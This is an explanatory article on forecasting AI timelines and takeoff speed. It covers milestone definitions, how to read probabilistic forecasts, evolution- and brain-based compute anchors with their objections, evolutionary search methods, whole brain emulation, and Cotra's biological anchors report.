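# How long the transition to superhuman AI may take: the evidence for slow and fast timelines

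## What is being forecast, and the terms needed to follow it

AI forecasting means estimating when AI will reach particular levels of ability and how quickly it will move from one level to the next. The idea that the last stretch might go very fast goes back to at least 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off runaway improvement. Academics, AI companies, forecasting groups and prediction markets now publish estimates that differ by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reported that the latest large survey of AI researchers gave a median estimate of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. Prediction markets and models based on computing power pointed to the 2030s, and some leaders of AI companies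 expected human-level systems within one to four years.

Part of this disagreement comes from confusing timelines with transition speed. A timeline is a forecast of when a named milestone will arrive. Transition speed, which most of the literature calls "takeoff speed", is the time between two milestones, usually from AI about as capable as a human to AI far beyond any human. Someone can be fairly sure of one and have no idea about the other.

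### The milestones

The most common milestone is also the vaguest. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work a human can, but authors set the bar in different places. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) has "generally smarter than humans". Sarma and colleagues ask for less: systems that match or beat people at most of the work the economy pays for, in many different fields. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative forecast from the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, the forecasters mostly give up on the term and use narrower milestones. From easiest to hardest, the order is roughly this:

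| Milestone | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human ones without AI |
| Transformative AI | AI's effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution |
| AGI | AI can do roughly all the cognitive work a human can |
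| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Transformative AI is hard to place among these terms because it is defined by its effects, while the others are defined by ability. Systems well short of AGI might remake the economy if companies adopted them everywhere, and AGI might change little for years without wide adoption. AGI has no fixed place among the terms either. The AI Futures Project equates it with Top-Expert-Dominating AI in the charts of its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

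The group gives a test for the two hardest milestones. An AI counts as Top-Expert-Dominating if, with three months' preparation and the resources of a large technology company, it could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States. It counts as a superintelligence if it could do those same jobs and its lead over the best human were twice the best human's lead over the median professional.

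"Automated" can mean several things in these forecasts. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, writing on Planned Obsolescence in 2026, split it into adequacy, parity and supremacy. AI is adequate in a field once it can make any progress there without humans. It reaches parity when removing the AI would slow the field more than removing the people would. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would increase output, as is already true in chess. The test for an Automated Coder is a parity test, so a company could pass it while its engineers were still better than the AI at many important subtasks. Cotra expected adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. She noted that when a forecast is only a few years out, changing the definition can easily double or triple the wait.

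Some people also use "timeline" for events other than AI reaching a given level of ability. The examples that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *Quickly, There's No Time* include the time until AI has a given impact on the physical world and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

### Early or late, slow or fast

In the same 2023 essay, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arranged the two quantities in a two-by-two grid. People hold, or have at least described, views in all four quadrants.

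The AI Futures Project now expects the transition to be early and fast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028.

Cotra suspects that many people who do not worry much about AI expect AGI to arrive early and the transition after it to be slow. In an earlier post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra described people who expect AGI within a few years but think it will only sustain 2% economic growth a little longer, or add half a percentage point. But people with the shortest timelines tend to mean something milder by "AGI", which makes the transition look longer because it is measured from an earlier point.

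A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* gave a numerical example of how AI could arrive late and the transition still be fast. Suppose superintelligence takes 10<sup>34</sup> arithmetic operations to train, and the first transformative AI takes 3 × 10<sup>33</sup>. Both totals are so large that both systems are far off, but they differ by a factor of only about three, so developers who can train the first system might be able to train the second a year later. Anyone who predicted in 2000 that a short transition would take place just before 2029 was likewise predicting a late arrival and a fast transition.

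The researchers' survey can serve for late and slow. Its median for machines better than humans at every task was 2047, and its median for the full automation of labour was 2116, a gap of 69 years. (The gap is partly an effect of how the survey put its questions, so it is better as an illustration than as an estimate.)

When the transition starts and how long it takes are separate quantities, but they may be correlated, and people disagree about whether an early start makes a fast transition more or less likely. Altman thought an early start favours a slow transition, because there would be less of a "compute overhang", a stock of chips already built that a new method could exploit at once. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes the same argument, and grants that a slow transition under long timelines would be safer still if one could count on getting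 it. In the AI Futures Project's model, early starts instead go with fast transitions, because some of the parameters that make AI speed up research before coding is fully automatic also make it speed up research afterwards. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's builders, is not sure that this is correct. He gives a version of Altman's reason, which is that on long timelines vast amounts of compute will have piled up by the time the key methods arrive. No transition of this kind has happened, so there is no data from which to measure the correlation.

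### What "slow" means

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified transitions from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence by how long they take. A slow transition takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test for a slow takeoff based on economic output rather than intelligence. A takeoff is slow if world output finishes doubling over a four-year period before the start of the first one-year period in which it doubles. An economy that grows 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one takes 100%. Even a slow takeoff, by this definition, would therefore involve faster world economic growth than any on record.

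AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* searched estimates of gross world product for exceptions to this pattern, meaning times when output doubled without first having doubled within a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in 1,000 years although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000. It found another, less certain, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. A takeoff that is fast in Christiano's sense would therefore be very unusual, though estimates of output in 4000 BC are unreliable.

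The same future can be slow, moderate or fast depending on the definition. In one imagined scenario, world output doubles between 2030 and 2034 as improving AI spreads through industry. AI reaches human level in all areas in 2034 and becomes superintelligent eight months later. Christiano would call this slow, and on Bostrom's scale it is moderate. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, would call it fast, because they use that term for anything on a scale of months, weeks or days.

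A takeoff can also be slow when measured by technology but fast when measured by output. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves gradually but makes up a small part of the economy until just before it becomes transformative. Output growth therefore barely changes until AI takes over, then rises sharply.

"Slow" is also often used to mean "smooth", which causes confusion. If weaker systems are already useful, they do more in the years before AGI than they would if one late insight made all the difference. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* points out that when slow and fast takeoffs are plotted on one graph, the "slow" curve is higher at every point. Smooth progress, with no sudden jumps, can also be fast. Cotra and Piper argue in *Continuous doesn't mean slow* that a laboratory whose AI could fully replace its employees could multiply its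 workforce 100,000-fold and might have vastly superhuman systems in under a year.

One commenter on the LessWrong post observed that "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another, and generally prefers to name a start point, an end point and a number. Several forecasters do something like this. Tom Davidson's main measure, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, is the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to when it could automate all of them. Cotra prefers to ask how many years of progress at the old human pace, in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, would happen in one calendar year once AI does all the scientists' thinking.

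### How AI systems improve

Almost all leading AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight, which is set by training. To train a language model, an algorithm gives it a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, and then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After billions or trillions of examples, the network has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning that no programmer wrote down. This stage is called pre-training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

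Scaling means doing the same thing with a larger network, more data and more computation. According to Bengio and colleagues, most of the past decade's advances came from larger training runs. The size of a run is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. If 100,000 chips each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for 100 days, the run uses nearly 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Because the numbers are so large, forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

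AI progress comes from better methods as well as more chips. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same result with less computation, which is called algorithmic progress. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so a company that uses ten times as many FLOP as before, with methods three times as efficient, has raised its effective compute thirtyfold. A weakness of the concept is that the efficiency gain depends on how ability is measured. The AI Futures Project, whose model depends on the concept, concedes in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that treating training compute as a single number that determines ability "seems increasingly fraught".

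Effective compute lets modellers convert a gap in ability into a length of time. Davidson's best guess was that training AGI needs 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) as much effective compute as training an AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks. The transition would take four years if effective compute grew tenfold a year, or two years if AI's own contribution to research raised that growth to a hundredfold a year. Much of the dispute about transition speed is about the size of the gap and how much AI itself would speed up progress across it.

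After pre-training, developers refine the network. Since about 2024, the most important technique for this has been "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", in which the model learns from automatically checked answers. The model attempts a mathematics problem or writes a program, software checks the answer or tests the program, and the training algorithm makes whatever led to a correct result more likely next time. Because no person has to grade the results, developers can repeat this an enormous number of times, but only on tasks where software can check the result. Models trained this way work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. This takes more computation per question, so a system's abilities no longer depend only on the size of its training run.

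### Reading a forecast

A careful forecaster gives a range of dates, with the probability that the event will happen by each one. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put a 10% chance on an Automated Coder by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The middle date is the median, meaning Lifland thought the milestone was as likely to come before mid-2032 as after. The forecast gives an 80% chance that it will come between mid-2027 and 2085.

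The spread is very lopsided. The early half spans five years and the late half more than fifty, with a one-in-ten chance left for dates after 2085 or never. This is typical, because a milestone cannot arrive before today but can be delayed almost without limit. A headline like "experts expect AI to automate coding in 2032" therefore badly misreports the forecast. An arrival in 2028 would not have shown Lifland to be wrong either, because that date was well inside the range.

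Forecasts of transition speed take the same form. Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder in less than a year and a 60% chance that it would follow in less than three, so his median gap was between one and three years. Subtracting one median date from the other can give a badly wrong figure for the median gap. For example, there might be three equally likely futures in which the Automated Coder arrives in 2028, 2030 or 2040, and superintelligence follows after eight years, one year and one year respectively. The median dates are 2030 and 2036, which are six years apart, but the median gap is one year.

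Most forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Lifland and colleagues make this assumption for their 2027 date. The AI Futures Project was unclear about it until August 2026, when its forecasters found that some of them had been assuming full speed, while their published notes implied that they had allowed for slowdowns. They decided to forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Mowshowitz notes that an agreement among laboratories or governments to pace or pause development would lengthen all these timelines. The overall probability that a milestone arrives by a given year is therefore lower than the published one. If a forecaster gives 60% assuming full speed, and there is a one-in-four chance of a slowdown long enough to push the milestone past that year, the overall probability is 45%.

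## Simulating evolution or copying the brain as routes to human-level AI

Some forecasters start from the human brain because it is the one system that everyone accepts as having human-level intelligence. Natural selection produced it without a plan, so people with fast enough computers should be able to produce human-level intelligence too, at worst by simulating evolution or copying the brain. The leading AI companies use neither method. Forecasters care about these routes mainly because the computing power such laborious methods would need puts a rough upper limit on how difficult human-level AI can be to build.

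### The argument from evolution

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1976 that the evolution of intelligence suggests engineers can build it too, just as birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two versions of this argument. In the first, if blind selection produced intelligence, designs for it can't be terribly hard to find, and engineers will probably find one by some method. In the second, engineers could run a genetic algorithm, a program that keeps a population of candidate solutions, alters them at random and breeds from those that score best, until it had done as much selection as nature did.

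The brute-search version has three requirements. The first is that evolution produced human intelligence, which nobody in this debate disputes. The other two are more doubtful. Evolution must have produced it without extraordinary luck, or a single repeat would probably fail, and computers must become fast enough to get through nature's amount of selection in years rather than aeons.

### The cost of re-running evolution

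Most of evolution's work is irrelevant to an engineer, who can run a computer on mains electricity and need not reinvent the chemistry of the cell. Shulman and Bostrom therefore count only animals with nervous systems, which have existed for less than a billion years. They count neurons rather than animals because scoring the candidates usually takes the most computation in a genetic algorithm, and scoring a brain means letting it grow, learn and act. About 10<sup>19</sup> insects are alive at any time. At a generous 100,000 neurons each, the number in a fruit fly, they have 10<sup>24</sup> neurons in total, which Shulman and Bostrom multiply by ten to account for all other animals.

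The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how much of its biology the model has to include. The table multiplies each model's computation per neuron by 10<sup>25</sup> neurons, and then by a billion to fit a billion years of evolution into a one-year run.

| How the simulation treats neurons | FLOP per second for one neuron | FLOP per second to re-run evolution in a year |
|---|---|---|
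| Groups of neurons as single units | 1 to 10 | 10<sup>34</sup> to 10<sup>35</sup> |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10<sup>37</sup> |
| Electrically realistic neurons (the Hodgkin-Huxley model) | 1.2 million | 10<sup>40</sup> |
| Neurons divided into many compartments | 10<sup>9</sup> to 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>43</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> FLOP per second, or about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> FLOP over the whole year. Their inputs give 10<sup>44</sup> for the top of the range but 10<sup>34</sup> for the bottom, so the published 10<sup>31</sup> looks like a mistake. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second. Under Moore's law, ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years. A century at that pace would add fifteen orders of magnitude and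 bring the supercomputer to 10<sup>31</sup>, which is the bottom of the published range but only a thousandth of the corrected minimum.

An engineer could be less wasteful than nature, though. Natural selection favoured intelligence only where it helped an animal to breed, and often selected against it, because large brains use a lot of energy and take long to mature. Much selection went into other things, such as the arms race between parasites and immune systems. A designed search could use tests of reasoning that get gradually harder, and skip mutations already known to be lethal. Shulman and Bostrom expect this to greatly reduce the computation needed, but they cannot say whether by five, ten or 25 orders of magnitude. The brute-search argument might need a reduction of as many as 30, and they doubt that the argument works.

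Eight years later Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made a similar count and turned it into a forecasting tool, the evolution anchor. (TAI is transformative AI.) It is one of six such estimates in the report, and the highest. The calculation has two parts:

- Time. The first animals with neurons lived roughly 600 million years ago, which is about 10<sup>16</sup> seconds.
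- Computation per second. Cotra takes the nematode, a tiny worm, as the average ancestor. About 10<sup>21</sup> nematodes are alive at once, and each nervous system does the equivalent of perhaps 10,000 FLOP per second, which makes 10<sup>25</sup> in all.

Multiplying the two gives 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. The choice of the nematode makes little difference, because the seven billion humans alive today, at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second each, add up to nearly the same total as the worms. The result is close to the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, about 3 × 10<sup>41</sup>. This agreement gives the estimate some support, although both figures rest on guesses about how much computation a neuron does.

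Cotra did not expect anyone to need this much compute. The estimate became the centre of a distribution with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and a long tail towards lower values, and Cotra gave that distribution only a tenth of the weight in the overall forecast. The anchor is mainly useful as a ceiling. Cotra put the chance that even this much compute would not be enough with 2020 methods at about 10%, and thought 25% was defensible but not 50%.

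One reason was that neural networks were already far more efficient than evolution. AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, took about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train, less than animal brains used in one second of evolutionary history. If training were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals. The gap has since grown. Models trained with less than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, which is 100 seconds of evolution on Cotra's count, now write working software. The anchor is therefore a very poor central estimate. It could still be a sound upper bound, but only if evolution's success was not a fluke.

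### Whether Earth was lucky

Whether human-level intelligence evolves on most planets that have life or on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup>, every civilisation that looks into its past will find that intelligence evolved on its planet, because otherwise there would be nobody to look. Because of this observer selection effect, we can't simply infer from humanity's existence that intelligence evolves easily. If Earth was one of the few lucky planets, engineers might have to simulate evolution on a vast number of planets before one run succeeded, and 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP would not be an upper bound on the compute needed.

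How much the effect matters depends on how one should reason about being an observer, and philosophers disagree about that. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main rules with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if tails, a thousand. You wake up, learn that your room is one of the first ten, and have to judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

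Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all observers. Everyone is in one of the first ten rooms after heads, but only one person in a hundred is after tails, so finding yourself in one of those rooms should make you about 99% sure of heads. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Before you learn your room number, that makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms cancels this exactly, leaving even odds.

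The self-indication assumption favors universes with more observers like us, and a universe where intelligence evolves easily has far more of them. Someone who began undecided between easy and hard evolution should therefore think easy evolution 10<sup>1000</sup> times as likely, and no fossil evidence could outweigh that. But the same assumption makes anyone who gives the slightest chance to there being infinitely many observers like us become certain of it, and many people take this as a reason to distrust the assumption. Under the self-sampling assumption, our existence is almost no evidence of how easily intelligence evolves, so we have to rely on the details of natural history.

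Convergent evolution helps show how hard it was for intelligence to evolve, because the selection effect guarantees only that the ancestors of observers had whatever intelligence requires, not that other animals would have it too. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a small worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses have good memories and use tools. Crows, whose line split from ours some 300 million years ago, make tools, and elephants seem comparable to the great apes in some respects. So evolving fairly clever animals from the first nervous systems probably didn't take extreme luck.

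This leaves out the earliest and latest steps in the evolution of intelligence. According to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems like these evolved only once and may have been very improbable. No other living species has gone from the level of a crow or an elephant to that of a human, although humans may have prevented others from doing so by getting there first. An octopus's brain may also work in a way that doesn't scale up, just as chess programs beat people at chess but are no use for other kinds of thought. Fossil estimates of brain size, though old, suggest that relative brain size stagnated throughout the age of the dinosaurs and rose only after they died out. If so, crows, elephants and humans all owe their brains to the same accident, the extinction of the dinosaurs.

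The other kind of evidence is timing, and it supports both sides. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will stay habitable for roughly another billion. The physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that the typical time for intelligence to evolve has no obvious reason to be close to the lifetime of a planet, and could be far shorter or far longer. If it were far shorter, most civilisations would appear early in their planet's life, and ours did not. This suggests that the typical time is far longer, and that intelligence evolved unusually quickly on Earth by chance.

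But Earth's history limits how many improbable steps evolution could have needed. The economist Robin Hanson compares the problem to picking several locks by trial and error within an hour, when some of them would usually take far longer. Among the rare people who open them all in time, the hard locks take roughly equal times, however different their difficulty, and the time left over at the end is about as long as each hard lock took. Earth had about 1.1 billion years left over, so there can't have been many hard steps. With seven, only 21% of the planets that completed them all would have finished as early as Earth did. The same model implies that at most one hard step fell within the six million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split. The differences between the two species are therefore unlikely to have required a long chain of improbable inventions, which is mildly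 encouraging for anyone hoping to get from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence by engineering.

*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Ahuja and Schmidt, describes the researcher Ege Erdil's attempt to estimate how much allowing for luck should raise the anchor. Using a later model of Hanson's, Erdil concluded that the increase should be no more than six orders of magnitude, to 10<sup>47</sup> FLOP. No correction would be needed if the abilities that matter all evolved in the last ten million years, because hard steps in that model are about 300 million years apart. Even six orders of magnitude is a far smaller correction than the figure of one planet in 10<sup>1000</sup> might suggest, but the estimate depends on the model being right.

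### What the neuron count leaves out

Cotra's figure covers only the computation in animals' brains. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2022) objected that a simulation would also have to compute what the animals saw, touched and ate, because which neurons fire depends on these inputs. Similarly, a program that learns to play Go by itself needs a simulated board as well as a simulated player. Sempere was unsure how much computation the figure leaves out. Simulating a world like that of the video game Minecraft takes only about 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per second, while simulating a whole planet with a realistic atmosphere might be too much for any existing supercomputer.

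Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that Cotra had considered how much compute environments would need and expected the model being trained to need more. Re-running evolution would use far more compute than other ways of training an AI, but the environment would not necessarily take up a larger share of that compute. The run might look more like playing fairly simple games for an extremely long time than like simulating a planet in detail.

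Another participant in the discussion calculated how detailed the simulated world could be. If brains take 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP per simulated second, using another 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> for the world would barely change the total. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is about 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per second for every 10-metre by 10-metre square, roughly the power of a good graphics card. This seems enough for a detailed landscape, but if each nematode needs that much computing power, the requirement rises by about seven orders of magnitude. At the extreme, one blogger estimated that simulating every molecule would take 10<sup>60</sup> FLOP.

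The objection holds, but how much it matters depends on how one uses the anchor. If the anchor gets a tenth of the weight in a forecast, adding six orders of magnitude to it barely changes the result. The objection matters much more to someone who relies on the anchor as a guarantee that human-level AI will be affordable by a certain date, because nobody knows how complex a world has to be for intelligence to evolve in it. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to answer that question but gave up after about fifteen hours.

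Erdil proposed an upper bound on evolution's computation based on energy. The Earth receives about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> joules a year from the Sun. Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, and dividing the Sun's energy by this minimum gives at most 10<sup>47</sup> erasures a year. Erdil then made rough reductions to this figure, because a single FLOP probably takes hundreds of erasures, real physical systems are tens of thousands of times less efficient than the limit, most sunlight doesn't contribute to evolution, and the Earth's surface is about a hundred times as warm as the temperature first assumed. That leaves 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP a year, or 10<sup>45</sup> over a billion years, which is ten thousand times Cotra's figure.

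Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical limit with the efficiency of living things, reasoning that a joule of sunlight, on average, did less computing than a joule spent in a human brain. Their upper bounds are 6 × 10<sup>40</sup> FLOP based on the brain's energy consumption and 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> based on the whole body's, both slightly below Cotra's 10<sup>41</sup>. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A brain that performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second on about 20 watts gets 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP from each joule. At that rate, a billion years of sunlight would yield 2 × 10<sup>47</sup> FLOP, so their much lower figures must depend on other large discounts. Published estimates of the brain's computing power also range from 10<sup>12</sup> to 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP per second. Most importantly, an energy bound limits how much computing nature can have done, but not how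 much a digital computer would need to imitate it, because imitating a physical process can easily take more energy than the process itself.

Ahuja and Schmidt also collected objections to the evolution anchor. Jennifer Lin thinks evolution searched a much larger space of brain designs than the neural networks of 2020 allow, so training those networks with more compute might never find the right design. Marius Hobbhahn argues instead that evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient compared with the way people actually train networks that the anchor deserves even less weight, about 3%.

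### Evolutionary methods in use today

Evolutionary algorithms have had a revival since then. Nearly all the well-known systems start from a neural network that has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and they use evolution only to refine what the network produces. News of AI that "evolves" therefore doesn't usually mean progress towards re-running natural history.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known system that uses a language model to evolve computer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it works. The system keeps a population of programs, each of which encodes a possible solution to a problem. A language model rewrites parts of some of the better programs, which plays the role of mutation. An evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results, and the best go into the next round. The method works well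 where a computer can check an answer, and mathematicians have used AlphaEvolve and its imitators to improve on a number of known results. For instance, *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used such a system to find better grids of ones and zeros that avoid certain patterns.

In such a system, a model trained on most published mathematics proposes the mutations, so they are not random. People also have to design the fitness test, which the environment provided in nature. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that specialists working with AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would steer it towards valid solutions.

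In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four evolutionary coding agents on sixteen problems in mathematics and competitive programming, and had a language model label every change to the code. The most common change was to a numerical setting. Changes to a program's structure were rarer but more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines that the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. The winning program was typically only four to six generations from the starting one, and most of the remaining effort went into dead ends. Some gains on public tests did not carry over to hidden ones. On one programming problem, two systems both improved their public scores, but on hidden tests one gained about 1,600 rating points and the other lost about as many.

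These 121 runs involved little evolution. They produced 10,672 different programs, an average of fewer than 100 per run. A search that small can succeed only because the language model already has most of the answer. The runs lasted just 100 steps and used models that are no longer the best available, so they don't show how far the method can go.

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same idea to AI agents. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are almost never available, so *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces them with tests. The system keeps an archive of coding agents and selects some as parents, each of which modifies its own code to make a new agent. The rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive stay fixed. Later systems loosen these rules.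 *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that *Hyperagents* makes the modification procedure editable too, and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by its whole line of descendants. The Darwin Gödel Machine changes the software around the language model, such as its tools and working procedures, but leaves the model itself as its developers trained it. It is therefore relevant to how fast AI might improve AI, but hardly relevant to whether selection could produce intelligence from nothing.

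Evolution strategies come closer to nature's method, because they change the network's weights. Ordinary training calculates which way to adjust each weight. An evolution strategy makes many copies of the network, adds small random changes to each, scores them all, and moves the weights towards the changes that scored well. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) found in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* that this can work on language models of up to eight billion weights. Researchers had long assumed it was hopeless for large networks, because there are billions of directions in which the weights could change. The test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. One seven-billion-weight model rose from 31% correct to 67%, against 55% with the best reinforcement-learning method they tried, and evolution strategies did better on all seven models.

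Surprisingly, a population of thirty copies was enough, whereas earlier work had used 10,000 or more on networks a thousand times smaller. The most likely explanation is that pre-training had already put the network near a good solution. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) speeds up a related method and extends it to models of up to 14 billion weights, again starting from models that others had already trained.

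At least one experiment started from scratch. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) trained a small language model from random weights, with populations of up to 1,048,576 copies. It reached 3.40 bits per byte, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which was better than the 3.58 from ordinary training. The model was still weak, since good language models need less than one bit per byte. It also learned from text that people wrote and got a score for every prediction, neither of which natural selection had.

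None of this work tests the brute-search argument. It gives some support to Shulman and Bostrom's guess that a designed search can use vastly less computation than nature's. But most of the reduction comes from starting with a trained network, and anyone with a good enough trained network has no reason to re-run evolution.

### Whole brain emulation

Another biological route is to copy the brain instead of simulating the evolution that produced it. Whole brain emulation would have three stages: scan a brain in enough detail to record its neurons and their connections, turn the scan into a working model of how each part behaves, and run the model on a computer. It would not depend on luck, as re-running evolution would, or require a theory of intelligence, but it would require an accurate understanding of the biology.

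Running the model is probably the easiest part of emulating a brain. A human brain has just under 10<sup>11</sup> neurons. Shulman and Bostrom's estimates of the computation needed per neuron imply that simulating them in real time would take about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second with very simple neurons, 10<sup>17</sup> with electrically realistic ones, and 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> with many compartments in each. A cluster of 100,000 modern AI chips performs about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second. A lack of arithmetic capacity therefore no longer rules out emulation, unless the simulation must include the chemistry inside each cell. Moving data around the simulation would be a separate problem.

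Scanning is much further behind. The first complete wiring diagram of an animal's nervous system, published in 1986, was of a nematode with 302 neurons. A diagram of the adult fruit fly's brain followed in 2024, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. That year a team from Harvard and Google also published a map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, which took up 1.4 petabytes. A whole human brain has more than a million times that volume.

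A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects another or how the chemicals around them change the effect, so it is not enough to simulate a brain. Biologists had the nematode's diagram for decades without being able to turn it into a simulation that reproduced all of the worm's behaviour. Modelling the fly has gone somewhat better. A model published in 2024 treated every neuron as the same simple unit, and still correctly predicted many of the neurons involved when a fly tastes sugar and extends its mouthparts to feed. But that is one reflex in an animal with less than two millionths as many neurons as a human brain, and the researchers could check the predictions only because they could switch single neurons on and off in living flies. Nobody can do that across a human brain, so even with a perfect scan, much of the modelling would be guesswork.

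## Dates from the computing power a brain-sized neural network would need

The best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s, Cotra's 2020 report containing the evolution anchor, estimated how much compute it would take to train a neural network about as powerful as a human brain, and when a developer could first afford it. This required only a rough figure for how much computing a brain does, whereas emulating a brain would take detailed knowledge of how it works. The report's median date for transformative AI was about 2050. That now looks much too late, and most of the error comes from one input.

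Cotra first estimated the compute needed to train transformative AI with 2020 methods. She then projected how much effective compute the largest training run would use in each later year. The forecast date is the year when the projection reaches the requirement.

### How much compute the training would take

Cotra estimated the human brain's computing power at about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. The brain has up to 10<sup>15</sup> connections, each is active about once a second, and each activation is equivalent to roughly one operation. Human technology tends to be less efficient than natural counterparts, so she assumed that an AI would need ten times as much, or 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per "subjective second". A subjective second is the time the AI takes to handle as much information as a person does in one second. A network that used this much computation and was built like those of 2020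 would have about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> weights, compared with about 10<sup>11</sup> in GPT-3, the leading language model of the time.

Training such a network takes far more computation than running it:

Training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples

The number of examples needed rises almost in proportion to the number of weights. The length of an example is harder to estimate. Cotra called it the effective horizon length, meaning how long a model has to run before it is possible to tell whether a change made it better or worse. It is about a second for predicting the next word but could be years for running a company. If a network needs 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> examples of 32 seconds each, training takes about 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP, and this total rises in proportion to the length of an example.

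Cotra thought any horizon length from one second to several years was plausible, and considered this the biggest uncertainty in the report. Much depends on whether skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones. In one simple model, a fixed share of the training examples goes to the shortest skills, the same share of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on up to skills that play out over 32 years. The average example lasts 15 minutes if that share is 80%, and 4.4 years if it is 20%. She therefore split the neural-network estimate into three anchors, with short, medium and long horizons.

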